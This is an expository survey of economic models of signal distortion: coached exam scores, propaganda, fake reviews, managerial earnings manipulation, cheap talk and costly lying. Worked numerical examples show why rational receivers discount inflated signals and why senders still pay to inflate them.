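# Distorting a Receiver's Signal: Credulity, Costly Manipulation, and the Contrast with Replacing the Signal

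## Signals and the ways a sender can interfere with them

In economic models of signal distortion, a receiver wants to learn some fact and observes a signal that tends to move with it. A sender, who benefits when the receiver has a favorable view of that fact, spends money or effort to push the signal up. For example, a manager spends time doctoring the accounts to report higher profits, a family buys intensive coaching before a university entrance exam, or a government inflates the public record of its performance. Economists and political scientists use these models to study company reports, elections, hiring and the entry of new firms into a market.

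This behaviour is puzzling if receivers are at all clever. Little (2017), in *Propaganda and credulity*, asks why anyone in politics would go to the trouble and embarrassment of lying if the audience knows about the lies and adjusts for them. Perhaps some of the audience does not adjust, or adjusts but still cannot recover all the information. In a second family of models, the receiver has no evidence of her own and relies on whatever the sender tells her or arranges for her to see. Persuasion works under different conditions in the two families, so it helps to be able to tell them apart.

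### What an exam score reveals

Suppose an admissions officer, the receiver, wants to know a candidate's ability. Ability is the state, written θ, which is the fact the receiver cares about but cannot see. For simplicity, candidates are either weak, with an ability of 50, or strong, with an ability of 60, and half of them are strong. The officer's prior, her belief before she has any evidence about this particular candidate, is therefore that the candidate is strong with probability one half.

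Her evidence is a candidate's exam score, which is the signal. Half of candidates score exactly their ability, a quarter have a bad day and score ten points lower, and a quarter have a good day and score ten points higher. Economists call this variation noise. Jeitschko and Normann also illustrate noisy grades with a student who has a good or bad day during an exam.

A score of 60 might come from a strong candidate on an ordinary day or a weak one on a good day. Bayes' rule weights each explanation by how often it occurs. Strong candidates on ordinary days make up 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of all applicants, and weak ones on good days make up 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. So two-thirds of the people who score 60 are strong, and the officer's posterior (her belief after seeing the score) is a two-thirds chance that the candidate is strong.

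| Score | Share of applicants | Belief that the candidate is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 50 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| 60 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| 70 | 1/8 | 1 |

The average of the officer's beliefs, weighted by the share of applicants who produce each one, is 1/2, the same as the prior. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, a survey of models with rational receivers, proves that the average posterior equals the prior in any equilibrium. If the officer expected the score to raise her opinion on average, she should have raised it before opening the envelope. This requirement is usually called Bayes plausibility.

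Bayes plausibility fixes only the average of the officer's beliefs. Suppose she admits anyone she thinks is at least as likely to be strong as weak. If she sees exact scores, she admits applicants who scored in the 60s and 70s, half of the total. If the exam board told her only whether each applicant had reached 50, seven in eight would pass, and she would admit all of them because four in seven of those who passed would be strong. Her average belief that an applicant is strong would still be one half.

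The rule also holds only if the receiver correctly understands how scores are produced. Suppose every candidate buys coaching that adds ten points, and the officer doesn't know. She now places everyone one row too low in the table, where the beliefs are more favorable. If she takes an 80 as proof of strength, her average belief that a candidate is strong rises to 19/24, or about 0.79, although half of the candidates are still weak.

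When candidates choose how much coaching to buy, the officer has to account for those choices to interpret the scores correctly, and the choices depend on how she will interpret the scores. An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which each candidate does the best he can given how the officer responds, she does the best she can given her beliefs, and her beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from what candidates actually do. In this literature, a sophisticated receiver knows the sender's strategy and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

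### The basic model of distortion

Most distortion models are variations on one line:

s = θ + m + ε

The officer sees a score, the signal s = θ + m + ε, where θ is the state, m is the shift the sender adds, and ε is noise that averages zero and that nobody controls. The sender's manipulation cost is c(m). In the usual version, this cost is zero when the shift is zero, and each further point adds more to it than the last. Because the officer sees only the sum, a score of 70 could come from a strong candidate with ten points of luck or from the same candidate with ten points of coaching.

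*Equilibrium Persuasion* (Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda, 2015) uses this same exam story. The candidate knows his ability, wants only to get in, and can raise his expected score above his ability at a rising cost. (In the paper, m is the expected score itself, so the shift is m − t, where t is ability.) Little's propaganda model has no noise, and its sender, a government, chooses how far to inflate a public signal of its performance without knowing what that performance is. The government's payoff is the average support of its citizens minus c(m). Some governments in the model cannot manipulate the signal, and some citizens do not know whether theirs can.

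In both cases, a sender distorts a signal when he changes its value but that value, for any given shift, still depends on the state. The officer still has a signal if, under the same shift, she would see something different in a different state. In the additive model, one more point of ability raises the score by one point for any fixed amount of coaching.

That leftover dependence makes discounting possible. An officer who expects a shift of ten subtracts ten and reads the table as before. How well this works, and why senders still go to the trouble of manipulating the signal when it does, depends on details that the single equation doesn't specify.

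### Other ways to interfere

The clearest contrast with distorting a signal is replacing it, so that the receiver sees the sender's message instead of a signal of her own. For example, she might have only a candidate's word about his ability and no exam result. In cheap talk, which Crawford and Sobel introduced in 1982, the sender knows the state and can say anything without directly affecting his payoff. His message is informative only to the extent that his interests overlap with the receiver's, and it is uninformative if he wants the same action from her whatever the truth is. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies replacement with commitment, where the sender publicly designs, in advance, the test whose result the receiver will see.

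A sender suppresses a signal when he keeps all or part of it from the receiver without altering what gets through. A candidate who sat the exam twice and submits only the better score is suppressing the other. The standard benchmark is verifiable disclosure, which goes back to Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. In this setting, the sender may withhold information or be vague, but he cannot make a false claim. When the receiver knows that he has the evidence, she treats silence as bad news, which can lead him to reveal everything.

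A sender may instead change the signal's precision without changing its average. *Too Good To Be True?* (Espinosa and Ray, 2022) studies an agent who wants to keep his job and whose signal is centred on his true quality. He cannot move the centre or alter the result afterwards, but he can make the result more or less erratic, as a fund manager can by taking large risks. Extra noise raises some results and lowers others, rather than shifting them all in the same direction. Weak agents add more noise, so the employer learns to distrust very good results as well as very bad ones. When the unavoidable noise is small, she keeps the agent only if his result falls in a middle range.

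Some effort raises θ itself. When a student learns more mathematics, the officer has no reason to subtract anything from the score. Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda rule this out by assuming that effort has no intrinsic value to the receiver, which is harder to defend in education. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compared similar Brazilian students who took the same standardized test either as a low-stakes school accountability exam or as a high-stakes university admission exam. The score gap between rich and poor students widened when the stakes were high, which fits the idea that wealthier students bought preparation. If preparation were only an unequal m, scores should have become less informative about the students. Instead, they became more informative about how the students fared at college. Some of what looks like coaching either builds ability or goes along with traits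 that matter later, so it is hard to separate θ from m in exam data.

In a related kind of persuasion, the sender tries to change how the receiver forms beliefs from the evidence, while leaving the evidence and the receiver's access to it intact. In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019), the persuader takes past data as given and proposes a way of interpreting them. For example, a fund manager might argue that only the last three years of returns count.

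### Five questions for sorting models

Distortion and replacement differ in whether the receiver's observation still depends on the state. Four other distinctions explain most of the differences in results among models that share the same equation.

A sender's manipulation depends on whether he knows the state. A government that does not know its own performance applies the same shift whatever the truth is. A candidate who knows his ability can adjust the shift to it, buying a lot of coaching if he expects to fall just short of the cutoff and none if he has no chance of passing. Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda reserve the term "signal jamming" for senders who do not know the state, while Kyriazis and Lou (2025), in *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, use it for costly manipulation that the audience does not observe.

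The effect of a shift depends on whether the receiver can see it. If the officer had the coaching receipts, she could subtract the exact shift. Without them, she subtracts the shift she expects, and a candidate who buys more coaching than she expects gains from the difference.

If manipulation had no cost, a candidate would push his score up without limit. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) treats cheap talk, where lying is free, and verifiable disclosure, where lying is prohibitively costly, as the two ends of a scale, with most real misreporting in between.

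The last question is whether the sender can commit, meaning that he can publicly fix a rule in advance and something will hold him to it. Candidates who buy coaching cannot commit, since each would like to promise restraint and then buy another lesson.

| Model | Does what the receiver sees depend on the state? | Does the sender know the state? | Does she see the interference? | Cost | Commitment |
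|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda that inflates a public signal | Yes, point for point | No | No | Rises with the shift | No |
| Coached exam score | Yes | Yes | No | Rises with the shift | No |
| Noise chosen by the agent | Yes, on average | Yes | No | None in the basic version | No |
| Report with a lying cost | Through the cost of lying | Yes | No | Rises with distance from the truth | No |
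| Cheap talk | Only if the sender finds it useful | Yes | No | None | No |
| Verifiable disclosure | Yes, as far as he reveals it | Yes | She sees how vague he is | False claims impossible | No |
| Bayesian persuasion | As far as he designs it to | Not when he designs it | Yes | None | Yes |

### Hard cases

Fake reviews distort the average rating, which is what most shoppers look at, although each fake taken alone looks like replacement because it would read the same whatever the product was like. Suppose 80 genuine reviews average out to the product's true quality q, on a scale up to five, and the seller adds 20 fakes with five stars each. The displayed average is then 0.8q + 1, so a product worth 3 stars shows 3.4 and one worth 4.5 shows 4.6. This is distortion because the average still rises with quality, but it is not quite the basic kind. The lift is bigger for bad products, and a full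 star of real quality moves the displayed average by only 0.8. A shopper who knows the number of fakes can work backwards to q, while one who doesn't can only narrow it to a range. As the seller adds more fakes, the weight on genuine reviews falls towards zero, and at the limit the seller has replaced the signal. There is no sharp line between distortion and replacement.

A government can suppress a newspaper's signal by cutting damaging stories and leaving the rest alone, or distort it by lowering every unemployment figure by two points. If it writes the paper itself, it replaces the signal, and readers get only the government's message. In *A Model of Censorship and Propaganda*, Gehlbach, Vorobyev and Shirikov let a government use two instruments together. It sets the precision of an outside signal, which represents censorship, and chooses its own propaganda messages. Treating censorship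 as lost precision makes sense for a reader who uses the paper as a general guide to events, because missing stories make that guide less precise. It fits less well when the censor cuts only bad news, because the remaining coverage is then also biased in the government's favour.

In Leung's (2026) *Memory Manipulation*, the persuader changes which pieces of evidence the receiver recalls, much as nostalgic advertising prompts customers to remember a brand. He does not change the evidence or how the receiver interprets it. The receiver is fully Bayesian and knows the probability of recalling each kind of signal.

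In Leung's simplest example, there are two equally likely states, and the receiver has a single memory that points to the true one with a fixed probability. Suppose that probability is 0.8 and that, without manipulation, he recalls the memory 60 percent of the time whatever its content. Suppose also that the manipulator raises the recall rate to 90 percent for a memory that favours state 1 and cuts it to 30 percent for one that favours state 0.

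| What the receiver recalls | Chance without manipulation | Belief in state 1 | Chance with manipulation | Belief in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.275 |
| A memory for state 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| A memory for state 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The manipulation makes the receiver recall favourable memories more often, as the manipulator intended, but it also makes recalling nothing evidence against state 1. If the receiver held a memory for state 1, he would very probably have recalled it, so he most likely holds the other kind. The probability-weighted average of his beliefs is 0.5 in both halves of the table, as Bayes plausibility requires.

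In the general model, this backfiring dominates for people with few memories, while those with enough memories end up believing more strongly in the favoured state. If the manipulation is aggressive enough, a person with a very large memory becomes nearly certain of the wrong state. This can happen even to a Bayesian because he does not know how many memories he has. When a great many favourable ones come to mind, he badly underestimates how many unfavourable ones did not.

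By the definitions above, Leung's persuader suppresses rather than distorts, changing the odds that a memory surfaces but not the value of any memory that does. However, someone who forms an impression from the overall balance of what he recalls is using a total that the persuader has pushed upwards and that still varies with the truth. As with the fake reviews, the category depends on whether one looks at the single item or the total.

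### When a message behaves like a shifted signal

A padded recommendation letter seems to be a clear case of replacing the signal, because the officer sees no test of the student, only what an adviser chose to write. Yet people in universities talk about inflated letters the same way they talk about inflated grades, as if something had been added to a true value.

That way of talking makes sense if exaggerating hurts the adviser's conscience or reputation. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies reports of this kind, where the message is a literal statement about the state and lying hurts the sender more the further the message is from the truth. When there is no upper limit on what the sender can claim, the paper finds a separating equilibrium, in which each state produces a different message. Every message is inflated, meaning that it literally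 claims a state above the true one, and a sophisticated receiver works back to the true state.

The algebra shows why this resembles a coached exam. Let r be the report, c(r − θ) the cost of lying, and m the gap r − θ. Then r = θ + m and the sender's cost is c(m), which is the basic distortion model without noise. Kartik himself notes that the sender could be making a statement or be required to submit data that are costly to falsify, and that the mathematics is the same in both cases.

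The two signals depend on the truth for different reasons. In Little's propaganda model the dependence is mechanical, because a government that does not know θ cannot choose a shift that cancels it. The adviser's letter depends on the truth about the student only because bigger lies cost the adviser more.

An informed candidate sitting an exam falls between distorting a signal and replacing it. He knows θ, so he could choose whatever m brings his score to a given number, though manipulation is costly. Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda note that if their exam had no noise, a group of candidates with different abilities would all get exactly the score needed for admission. Within that group, the score would carry no information about ability. The clearest cases of distortion are therefore those where the sender doesn't know the state, because once he does, distortion is harder to distinguish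 from replacement.

An inflated letter can be a lie without doing any harm. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying from deception, which ordinary speech conflates. A message is a lie if it has an accepted meaning that the sender believes is false, regardless of how the audience interprets it. A message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have, which depends on how she interprets it. A glowing letter that the officer expects and marks down is a lie that deceives nobody, which Sobel calls puffery. Conversely, if every letter is inflated, an adviser who writes the plain truth deceives the officer, who marks his letter down too and thinks the student worse than he is.

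A coached exam score only partly fits this scheme. The candidate is not lying, because a score of 70 has no accepted meaning of the form "my ability is 70", or at least the candidate has not asserted it. Whether the candidate is deceiving the officer depends on the officer.

Sobel defines deception more broadly than some of the literature does. Kartik and colleagues take deception to mean inducing false beliefs and exploiting them, and they hold that such beliefs cannot occur in a traditional equilibrium, where everyone understands everyone's strategy. Suppose good and bad news are equally likely, and a sender with bad news claims good news half the time. A rational receiver who hears the claim believes it with probability two-thirds, which is how often it is true. On the narrower definition she has no false belief, because she is right on average. For Sobel, a sender with bad news who makes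 the claim has still deceived her, because she is worse informed than she would have been after an honest message, which would have lowered her belief in good news to zero.

Penalizing lying also has different effects from penalizing deception. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel 2026) gives the sender one cost for departing from what the language prescribes and another for leaving the receiver with a wrong estimate. The literally correct report equals the sender's real information plus some quirk of the available words, as when a student's grades run above or below his talent. With the lying cost alone, the sender inflates the report until the marginal cost of more bias equals the gain. If each extra point of report raises the receiver's estimate by β, and the marginal cost of a bias is c times its size, the sender chooses a bias of β/c. The report then has the form s = θ + m + ε,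 where θ is the real information, m is the constant bias and ε is the quirk. A higher c shrinks the bias but leaves the quirk unchanged. A higher deception cost makes the sender remove some of the quirk, so the receiver learns more, although the report moves further from the literal truth.

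## Why rational receivers undo a shift, and why senders still pay for it

Suppose a candidate knows no more about his ability than the admissions officer does, and he buys coaching before the exam. If she can work out how much he bought, she can subtract its effect and recover the score he would have got without it, so the coaching seems pointless. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, describes how many academic economists dismissed worries about inflated company earnings in the same way. They argued that managers could not systematically fool investors and so had no reason to sacrifice good investments to try.

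The officer can undo the shift, given some assumptions about what each side knows, but the candidate may still pay to make it.

### What the officer needs to know

The argument has four premises. The candidate does not know his own ability, so the shift is the same whatever the truth is.

The officer knows what the candidate stands to gain and what coaching costs him, so she can calculate how much he will buy. If some candidates had rich parents and she couldn't tell which, she would have to subtract an average amount, which would be too little for some candidates and too much for others.

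She is also rational, so she does this calculation correctly and applies Bayes' rule to what is left of the score.

Finally, she cannot see the coaching. She would undo the shift either way, but this explains why the candidate pays for coaching. If she could see how many points it added, she would subtract them all, and he would not pay for it.

### Solving the model

In the usual version, the state and the noise are independent and normally distributed. Here each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so an ability of 0 is average. The score is again s = θ + m + ε. The candidate's payoff is the officer's estimate of his ability minus a cost of m²/2.

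Suppose the officer expects a shift of x. She subtracts it from the score, which leaves s − x, and takes this to be the sum of ability and luck. With normal distributions, her best estimate of ability is a fixed fraction k of that sum, equal to ability's share of the total variance:

k = var(θ) / (var(θ) + var(ε)) = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2

Ability and luck vary equally, so she attributes half of any unusual result to ability. Her estimate is (s − x)/2.

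The candidate chooses m without knowing his ability or his luck, and he expects both to be zero. He therefore expects a score of m and an estimate of (m − x)/2, which makes his expected payoff

(m − x)/2 − m²/2

One more unit of coaching raises the estimate by 1/2 and costs the sender m at the margin, so he stops at m = 1/2. The officer's expectation x doesn't affect this choice because it lowers the sender's payoff by the same amount however much coaching he buys.

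The officer can do the same calculation, so in equilibrium x = 1/2. Her estimate becomes (θ + 1/2 + ε − 1/2)/2, or (θ + ε)/2, the same as if he had bought no coaching. It averages 0, the true average, so the candidate gains nothing from the 1/8 he spent. She still doesn't know his ability, because the score includes luck, but she knows as much as she would have without the coaching.

The candidate would add the same amount to his score even if he knew his ability, because each extra point raises the receiver's estimate by half a point whether he is weak or strong. His knowledge matters when his payoff is not proportional to her estimate, for instance when she can only admit or reject him. Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda observe that much earlier work found no persuasion after assuming either that the sender had no private information or that his payoff was linear in the receiver's estimate.

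### Why the candidate cannot just stop

If the candidate bought no coaching while the officer expected a shift of 1/2, she would subtract half a point that he never added, and on average she would put his ability at −1/4. He would save the 1/8 but end up worse off than if he had paid it.

| Candidate's average payoff | Officer expects no shift | Officer expects a shift of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| He buys no coaching | 0 | −1/4 |
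| He buys a shift of 1/2 | 1/8 | −1/8 |

In both columns, coaching makes him better off by 1/8. He would most like to cheat while the officer expects honesty, but she knows this and so doesn't expect it. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leads to an outcome that both dislike. The comparison is not exact in the exam case, because the officer loses nothing. Little says that governments in models of this type have to lie to keep up with expectations, since otherwise they would look weaker than they are.

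A candidate's promise to skip coaching doesn't help, because the officer would never find out if the candidate broke it. A low score from a candidate who kept the promise looks the same as a low score from a weaker one who had the usual coaching.

An enforced public ban on coaching would help the candidate. The officer would stop subtracting, he would stop paying for coaching, and his average payoff would rise from −1/8 to 0. The ban has to be public because it helps him by changing what the officer expects. If he had to obey a ban she didn't know about, she would still subtract, and his average payoff would be −1/4.

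Making coaching more expensive would also reduce the waste, as long as the officer knew about the increase. If the cost doubled to m², the candidate would buy a shift of only 1/4 and spend 1/16 in total, half as much as before. A more accurate exam would increase the waste. If the variance of luck fell from 1 to 1/4, with coaching at its original cost, the officer would put a weight of 0.8 on the discounted score, and the candidate would buy a shift of 0.8 for 0.32. She would learn more about him, but he would waste more than twice the original 1/8.

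### Predators and ambitious managers

Several economists developed this argument in the 1980s for different problems. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*, apply it to an established firm that wants to drive out a newcomer. The newcomer is unsure how profitable it will be, so it uses its current profit to decide whether to stay in the market. The established firm can lower that profit, for example by cutting its own prices, hoping the newcomer will conclude that its future profits will be low too.

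In other theories of predation, an established firm fights a newcomer to show that it is tough or has low costs. Here the newcomer already knows everything relevant about the established firm and is unsure only how well he himself can do. If he expects the price cuts and knows how much they cost him, he can add the lost profit back and judge his prospects as well as before. The established firm still has reason to cut prices, because if it didn't, he would mistake an unexpectedly good year for a sign of a good business and be more likely to stay. It therefore gives up profit without changing his judgment, although its customers gain some of that money through lower prices.

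Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1982, republished 1999) uses the argument to explain why people work hard when their pay doesn't depend on results. Employers judge a manager's talent from his output, which also depends on his effort and luck. He works hard because he hopes they will mistake some of the effort for talent and pay him more later. They expect the effort and allow for it, but he has to keep it up because a lazy year would look like a lack of talent. Heinsalu's *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (2018) corrects mathematical errors in Holmström's model with normal distributions without qualitatively changing the results.

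Effort is less clearly wasteful in this case, because it produces something as well as making the manager look good. Suppose that each unit of effort in the example above also produces output worth 1. The manager's effort of 1/2 then costs him 1/8 and produces 1/2, a net gain of 3/8. An effort of 1 would raise the net gain to 1/2. He therefore works too little, if anything, and a rule against trying to impress employers would lower the net gain.

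His incentive also weakens over time if his talent doesn't change. As employers become more certain of his talent, they put less weight on each new result, so k falls and so does his effort. A young manager therefore has more reason to work late than one with an established reputation.

### Borrowing from next year's earnings

In Stein's model, managers give up good investments. Earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a temporary part. Neither managers nor investors can observe the two parts separately, so investors use current earnings to forecast later ones. Managers can secretly raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, which is like borrowing at a bad interest rate.

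For example, a company might cut spending on client service and lose its clients' loyalty later, or raise its prices and lose market share. Investors would notice if it canceled a new factory, but they are much less likely to notice a cut in client service, because the accounts lump that spending with ordinary operating costs.

Managers do this because they care about the current share price as well as long-run earnings. In the model, they sell a fraction of their shares each year. Stein suggests that they might also fear a takeover that would force them to sell, or need to raise money by issuing new stock.

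Let r be the yearly return that investors require, π the fraction of shares that managers sell, and a the weight that investors put on the latest earnings when they forecast future ones. Managers keep borrowing until the last extra dollar of earnings this year costs them, next year,

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πa/r)

Suppose r is 10 percent, managers sell a tenth of their shares, and investors give the latest earnings a weight of one half. An extra dollar of earnings per share leads investors to expect another 50 cents every year after, which adds $5 to the share price. Managers collect that gain on the shares they sell and avoid next year's loss on them. By the formula, they will sacrifice up to $1.83 next year to report one more dollar now. If they planned to keep all their shares, they would stop at $1.10.

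In equilibrium, managers borrow the same amount from future earnings every year, so investors can subtract this year's borrowing, add back the cost of last year's, and recover what the company would have earned without manipulation. But the company is still worth less, because its managers turned down investments that would have paid off.

In Stein's model, managers become more short-sighted the more they care about their share price, even if they understand perfectly what moves it. This reverses an argument by the economist Michael Jensen, who blamed short-sightedness on managers caring too little about the price or misunderstanding what moves it.

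McConnell and Muscarella found that, outside the oil industry, share prices rose when companies announced more investment. Jensen inferred, partly from this finding, that managers who wanted a high share price had no reason to underinvest. Stein replies that if managers are too reluctant to invest, investors should be especially pleased by an announcement of more investment, because any project such managers approve must be very good. So the price rise doesn't rule out underinvestment.

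Jensen also pointed to start-ups like Genentech, which had high share prices while they invested heavily and lost money. Stein's formula allows for this, because a young biotechnology company's current earnings are a poor guide to its future. With a weight of zero on the latest earnings, the $1.83 in the example falls to $1.22. Managers of a mature company, whose earnings are a better guide, are under more pressure. Stein adds that merging the two kinds of company could be harmful, since the managers might cut the young company's research to prop up the combined earnings.

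The evidence that managers behave this way is weaker than the theoretical argument. Stein cites a survey of about 500 large companies in which American executives ranked a higher share price second among nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last. This is consistent with some managers feeling more pressure than others, but it doesn't show that they gave up good investments as a result.

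His case study of Analog Devices, a semiconductor company, comes closer. The company funded small technology firms through a venture subsidiary, and their losses did not appear in its income statement until accounting standards changed in 1985. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while the company's own research spending kept growing. However, Analog reported the venture expenses separately, so investors could have allowed for them, and it may have had other reasons to cut back.

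Better data might not settle the matter, because managers have the least reason to cut the investments that are easiest to measure, such as plant and equipment. Anyone who looked only at those could miss the problem entirely.

### What it means that nobody is fooled on average

*Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information* (Roberts and Milgrom, 1982) studies an established firm that charges low prices to discourage a rival from entering its market. If the rival knew the firm's costs, these prices would not affect whether the rival entered. If only the firm knows its costs, a low price can suggest that its costs are low and that competing with it would be unprofitable. Roberts and Milgrom conclude that, in equilibrium, observing such behavior cannot "systematically bias" the rival's expectations.

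Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda interpret this as a claim about averages, so it is a case of Bayes plausibility. The rival may still be too optimistic after some prices and too pessimistic after others.

The claim also doesn't settle how often the rival enters. Suppose half of established firms have low costs, and the rival would earn 10 by entering against a high-cost firm and lose 20 against a low-cost one. If he knew the costs, he would enter half of the time. Now suppose high-cost firms find it worthwhile to charge the same price as low-cost firms. He then learns nothing from the price, his belief stays at one half, and he expects to lose 5 on average by entering. So he always stays out, even though his beliefs are unbiased. Roberts and Milgrom find that entry can be less likely than it would be if the rival knew the costs, equally likely, or more likely.

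In the exam model, discounting gives the officer the same estimate she would have had without coaching for every combination of ability and luck, not just on average. She therefore makes the same decision about every candidate, even if she can only admit or reject him. Kyriazis and Lou note that receivers can also reverse the distortion when the sender knows the state, if each state leads to a different signal. They contrast this with cases where noise or pooling prevents the receiver from recovering what the sender knows. In those cases, a rational receiver's estimates are still right on average, but her decisions may change.

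### Dropping the premises

Models of lying costs instead assume that the sender knows the state. In *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026), managers know whether a setback is temporary, and those facing a temporary one underinvest to boost earnings and signal financial strength. Stein points out that investors at least learn something from this kind of waste, whereas they learn nothing new from signal jamming. An informed sender can also sway a rational receiver when the signal is noisy and the receiver has to make a yes-or-no decision.

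Some models relax the assumption that the receiver knows the sender's motives and costs. She is then unsure how much to subtract, so distortion makes the signal less informative. Models of credulity relax the assumption that every receiver is rational. In Bayesian persuasion, there is no hidden shift because the receiver knows how the sender designed the test, and the model doesn't assume that she has a signal of her own for him to distort.

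## Senders who know the truth and pay to misreport it

An adviser who recommends a student usually knows roughly how good the student is. He could describe a mediocre student and an excellent one in the same words, so an officer who discounts his praise by the usual amount might not learn how good the student is. Whether she does depends on how much exaggerating costs him and on the highest claim he can make.

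### How far the adviser exaggerates

Kartik and colleagues solve a simple case. Suppose the officer awards scholarships, and the state, written x here, is the student's ability, which can be any number from zero upwards. She wants the scholarship to equal x, and the adviser wants it to equal x + b, where b is his bias. Each loses the square of the gap between the actual scholarship and the one they wanted. The adviser sends a message m, which literally means "ability is m", and loses a further k(m − x)² for lying. The officer is sophisticated and knows both b and k.

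Suppose the adviser sends the message ρ(x) when ability is x, and that better students always get higher messages. The officer can then work out x from the message and awards exactly that. In equilibrium, the adviser must not want to exaggerate any more than he already does. If he raises his message slightly, her estimate rises by 1/ρ'(x) for each unit he adds, where ρ'(x) is the rate at which messages climb with ability. He is b short of the scholarship he wants, so this is worth 2b/ρ'(x) to him. The bigger lie costs him another 2k(ρ(x) − x). He stops when the two are equal:

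b = k·ρ'(x)·(ρ(x) − x)

Now let v be the inflation, ρ(x) − x, and let c = b/k. The condition becomes v' = c/v − 1, so inflation grows with ability as long as it is below c, and grows more slowly as it gets closer. The authors assume that the adviser tells the truth at x = 0, where the officer's estimate is already as low as it can go. The solution is then

x = −v − c·ln(1 − v/c)

The table shows the case where b and k are both 1, so c is also 1.

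| Ability | Inflation | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.64 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| 1.40 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| 3.62 | 0.99 | 4.61 |

Inflation never quite reaches 1. For most abilities the adviser adds nearly the same amount, b/k, much as the candidate bought the same coaching whatever his ability. If ability had no lower limit either, adding exactly b/k at every ability would satisfy the condition.

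### Inflation that hides nothing

Because each ability produces a different message, an officer who reads 2.30 can subtract 0.90 and award 1.40. In general, she subtracts c(1 − e^(−m/c)) from a message m, an amount that is small for faint praise and close to c for strong praise.

Telling the truth would backfire, as skipping coaching did for the candidate. If the adviser wrote 1.40 for the student whose ability is 1.40, she would conclude that ability was about 0.65. He would avoid the 0.81 cost of lying but lose about 2.08 from the smaller scholarship.

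An adviser also does not gain by copying the letter of a better student. Writing 2.30 for a student of ability 0.64 would carry a lying cost of 2.78, compared with only 0.81 for the better student's adviser. This resembles Michael Spence's 1973 theory of education, in which able people find schooling less costly and can use it to prove their ability. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) makes the connection explicit in a version where the receiver also has outside evidence.

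As with coaching, the adviser gains nothing from his spending, and a higher cost per unit would reduce the waste. For able students, the lie costs him about b²/k.

Kartik and colleagues prove that a fully revealing equilibrium exists for any positive k, but they don't show that people must end up in it. Other revealing equilibria start with some inflation even at zero, and there can be equilibria in which several abilities share a message. Kartik and colleagues follow the usual practice of studying the separating equilibrium when there is one, and they suggest that standard ways of ruling out implausible beliefs would select it.

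### Why free talk loses information

If lying were free, k would be zero, and the condition above could hold only if b were zero too. In any language that revealed ability exactly, the adviser would overstate ability by b, because doing so would cost him nothing.

With cheap talk, he can convey only a rough range. Suppose ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and b is 0.1. In the most informative equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser reveals only whether ability is above or below 0.3. The officer awards 0.65 to students above 0.3 and 0.15 to those below. An adviser whose student is exactly at 0.3 wants a scholarship of 0.4, midway between the two awards, so he doesn't mind which message he sends.

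Kartik and colleagues note that cheap talk still loses information when the state, here ability, is unbounded, provided the sender's bias doesn't shrink towards zero. The revealing equilibrium therefore depends on the cost of lying as well as on ability having no upper limit.

Cheap talk also gives no reason for letters to be too flattering rather than too harsh. Sobel shows that swapping the messages in a cheap-talk equilibrium, along with the receiver's interpretations of them, gives another equilibrium with the same outcome. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser could even tell the literal truth by saying "above 0.3" or "below 0.3". A model that explains inflation needs messages with a literal meaning and a sender who loses something by departing from it.

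### Running out of higher claims

Some scales do have a top. Kartik and colleagues think an unbounded state is reasonable for an analyst forecasting a share price, but not for a military expert advising how to split a fixed budget between the army and the air force. A form whose highest box is "outstanding" also limits what an adviser can report, even if talent itself has no limit.

Kartik (2009) studies the case where ability and claims both run from 0 to 1. To set a student apart from slightly weaker ones, an adviser must claim more than the truth, but the best student's adviser cannot claim more than 1. Kartik proves that ability therefore cannot be fully revealed, however costly lying is, in any equilibrium where better students never get lower claims. He concentrates on equilibria in which weaker students get distinct, inflated claims and the strongest all get the highest claim.

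With b = 0.1 again and k = 1, Kartik's conditions put the cutoff at an ability of about 0.86. Below it, the officer learns each student's ability exactly. Above it, every adviser claims 1, and she awards 0.93 in every case. An adviser whose student is right at the cutoff can claim 0.96 and get 0.86, or tell a bigger lie by claiming 1 and get 0.93, and he finds the two equally good. No adviser makes a claim between 0.96 and 1.

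The officer still learns far more than she would from cheap talk, with an average squared error of about 0.0002 instead of 0.031. If she let the adviser choose the scholarship, he would always choose 0.1 too much, for a squared error of 0.01. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that delegating the decision beats cheap talk whenever the conflict of interest is small enough. Kartik calculated that once lying costs are moderate, with k at least 1/4, the officer does better by reading letters than by delegating, whatever the bias.

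The ceiling matters less when the scale is longer. The group at the top is about 0.14 wide in this example. With the same b and k, it would be just as wide on a scale from 0 to 10, but it would contain only 1.4 percent of students. Treating the state as unbounded is therefore a reasonable approximation when the scale is long compared with b/k, but a poor one for a five-point grade.

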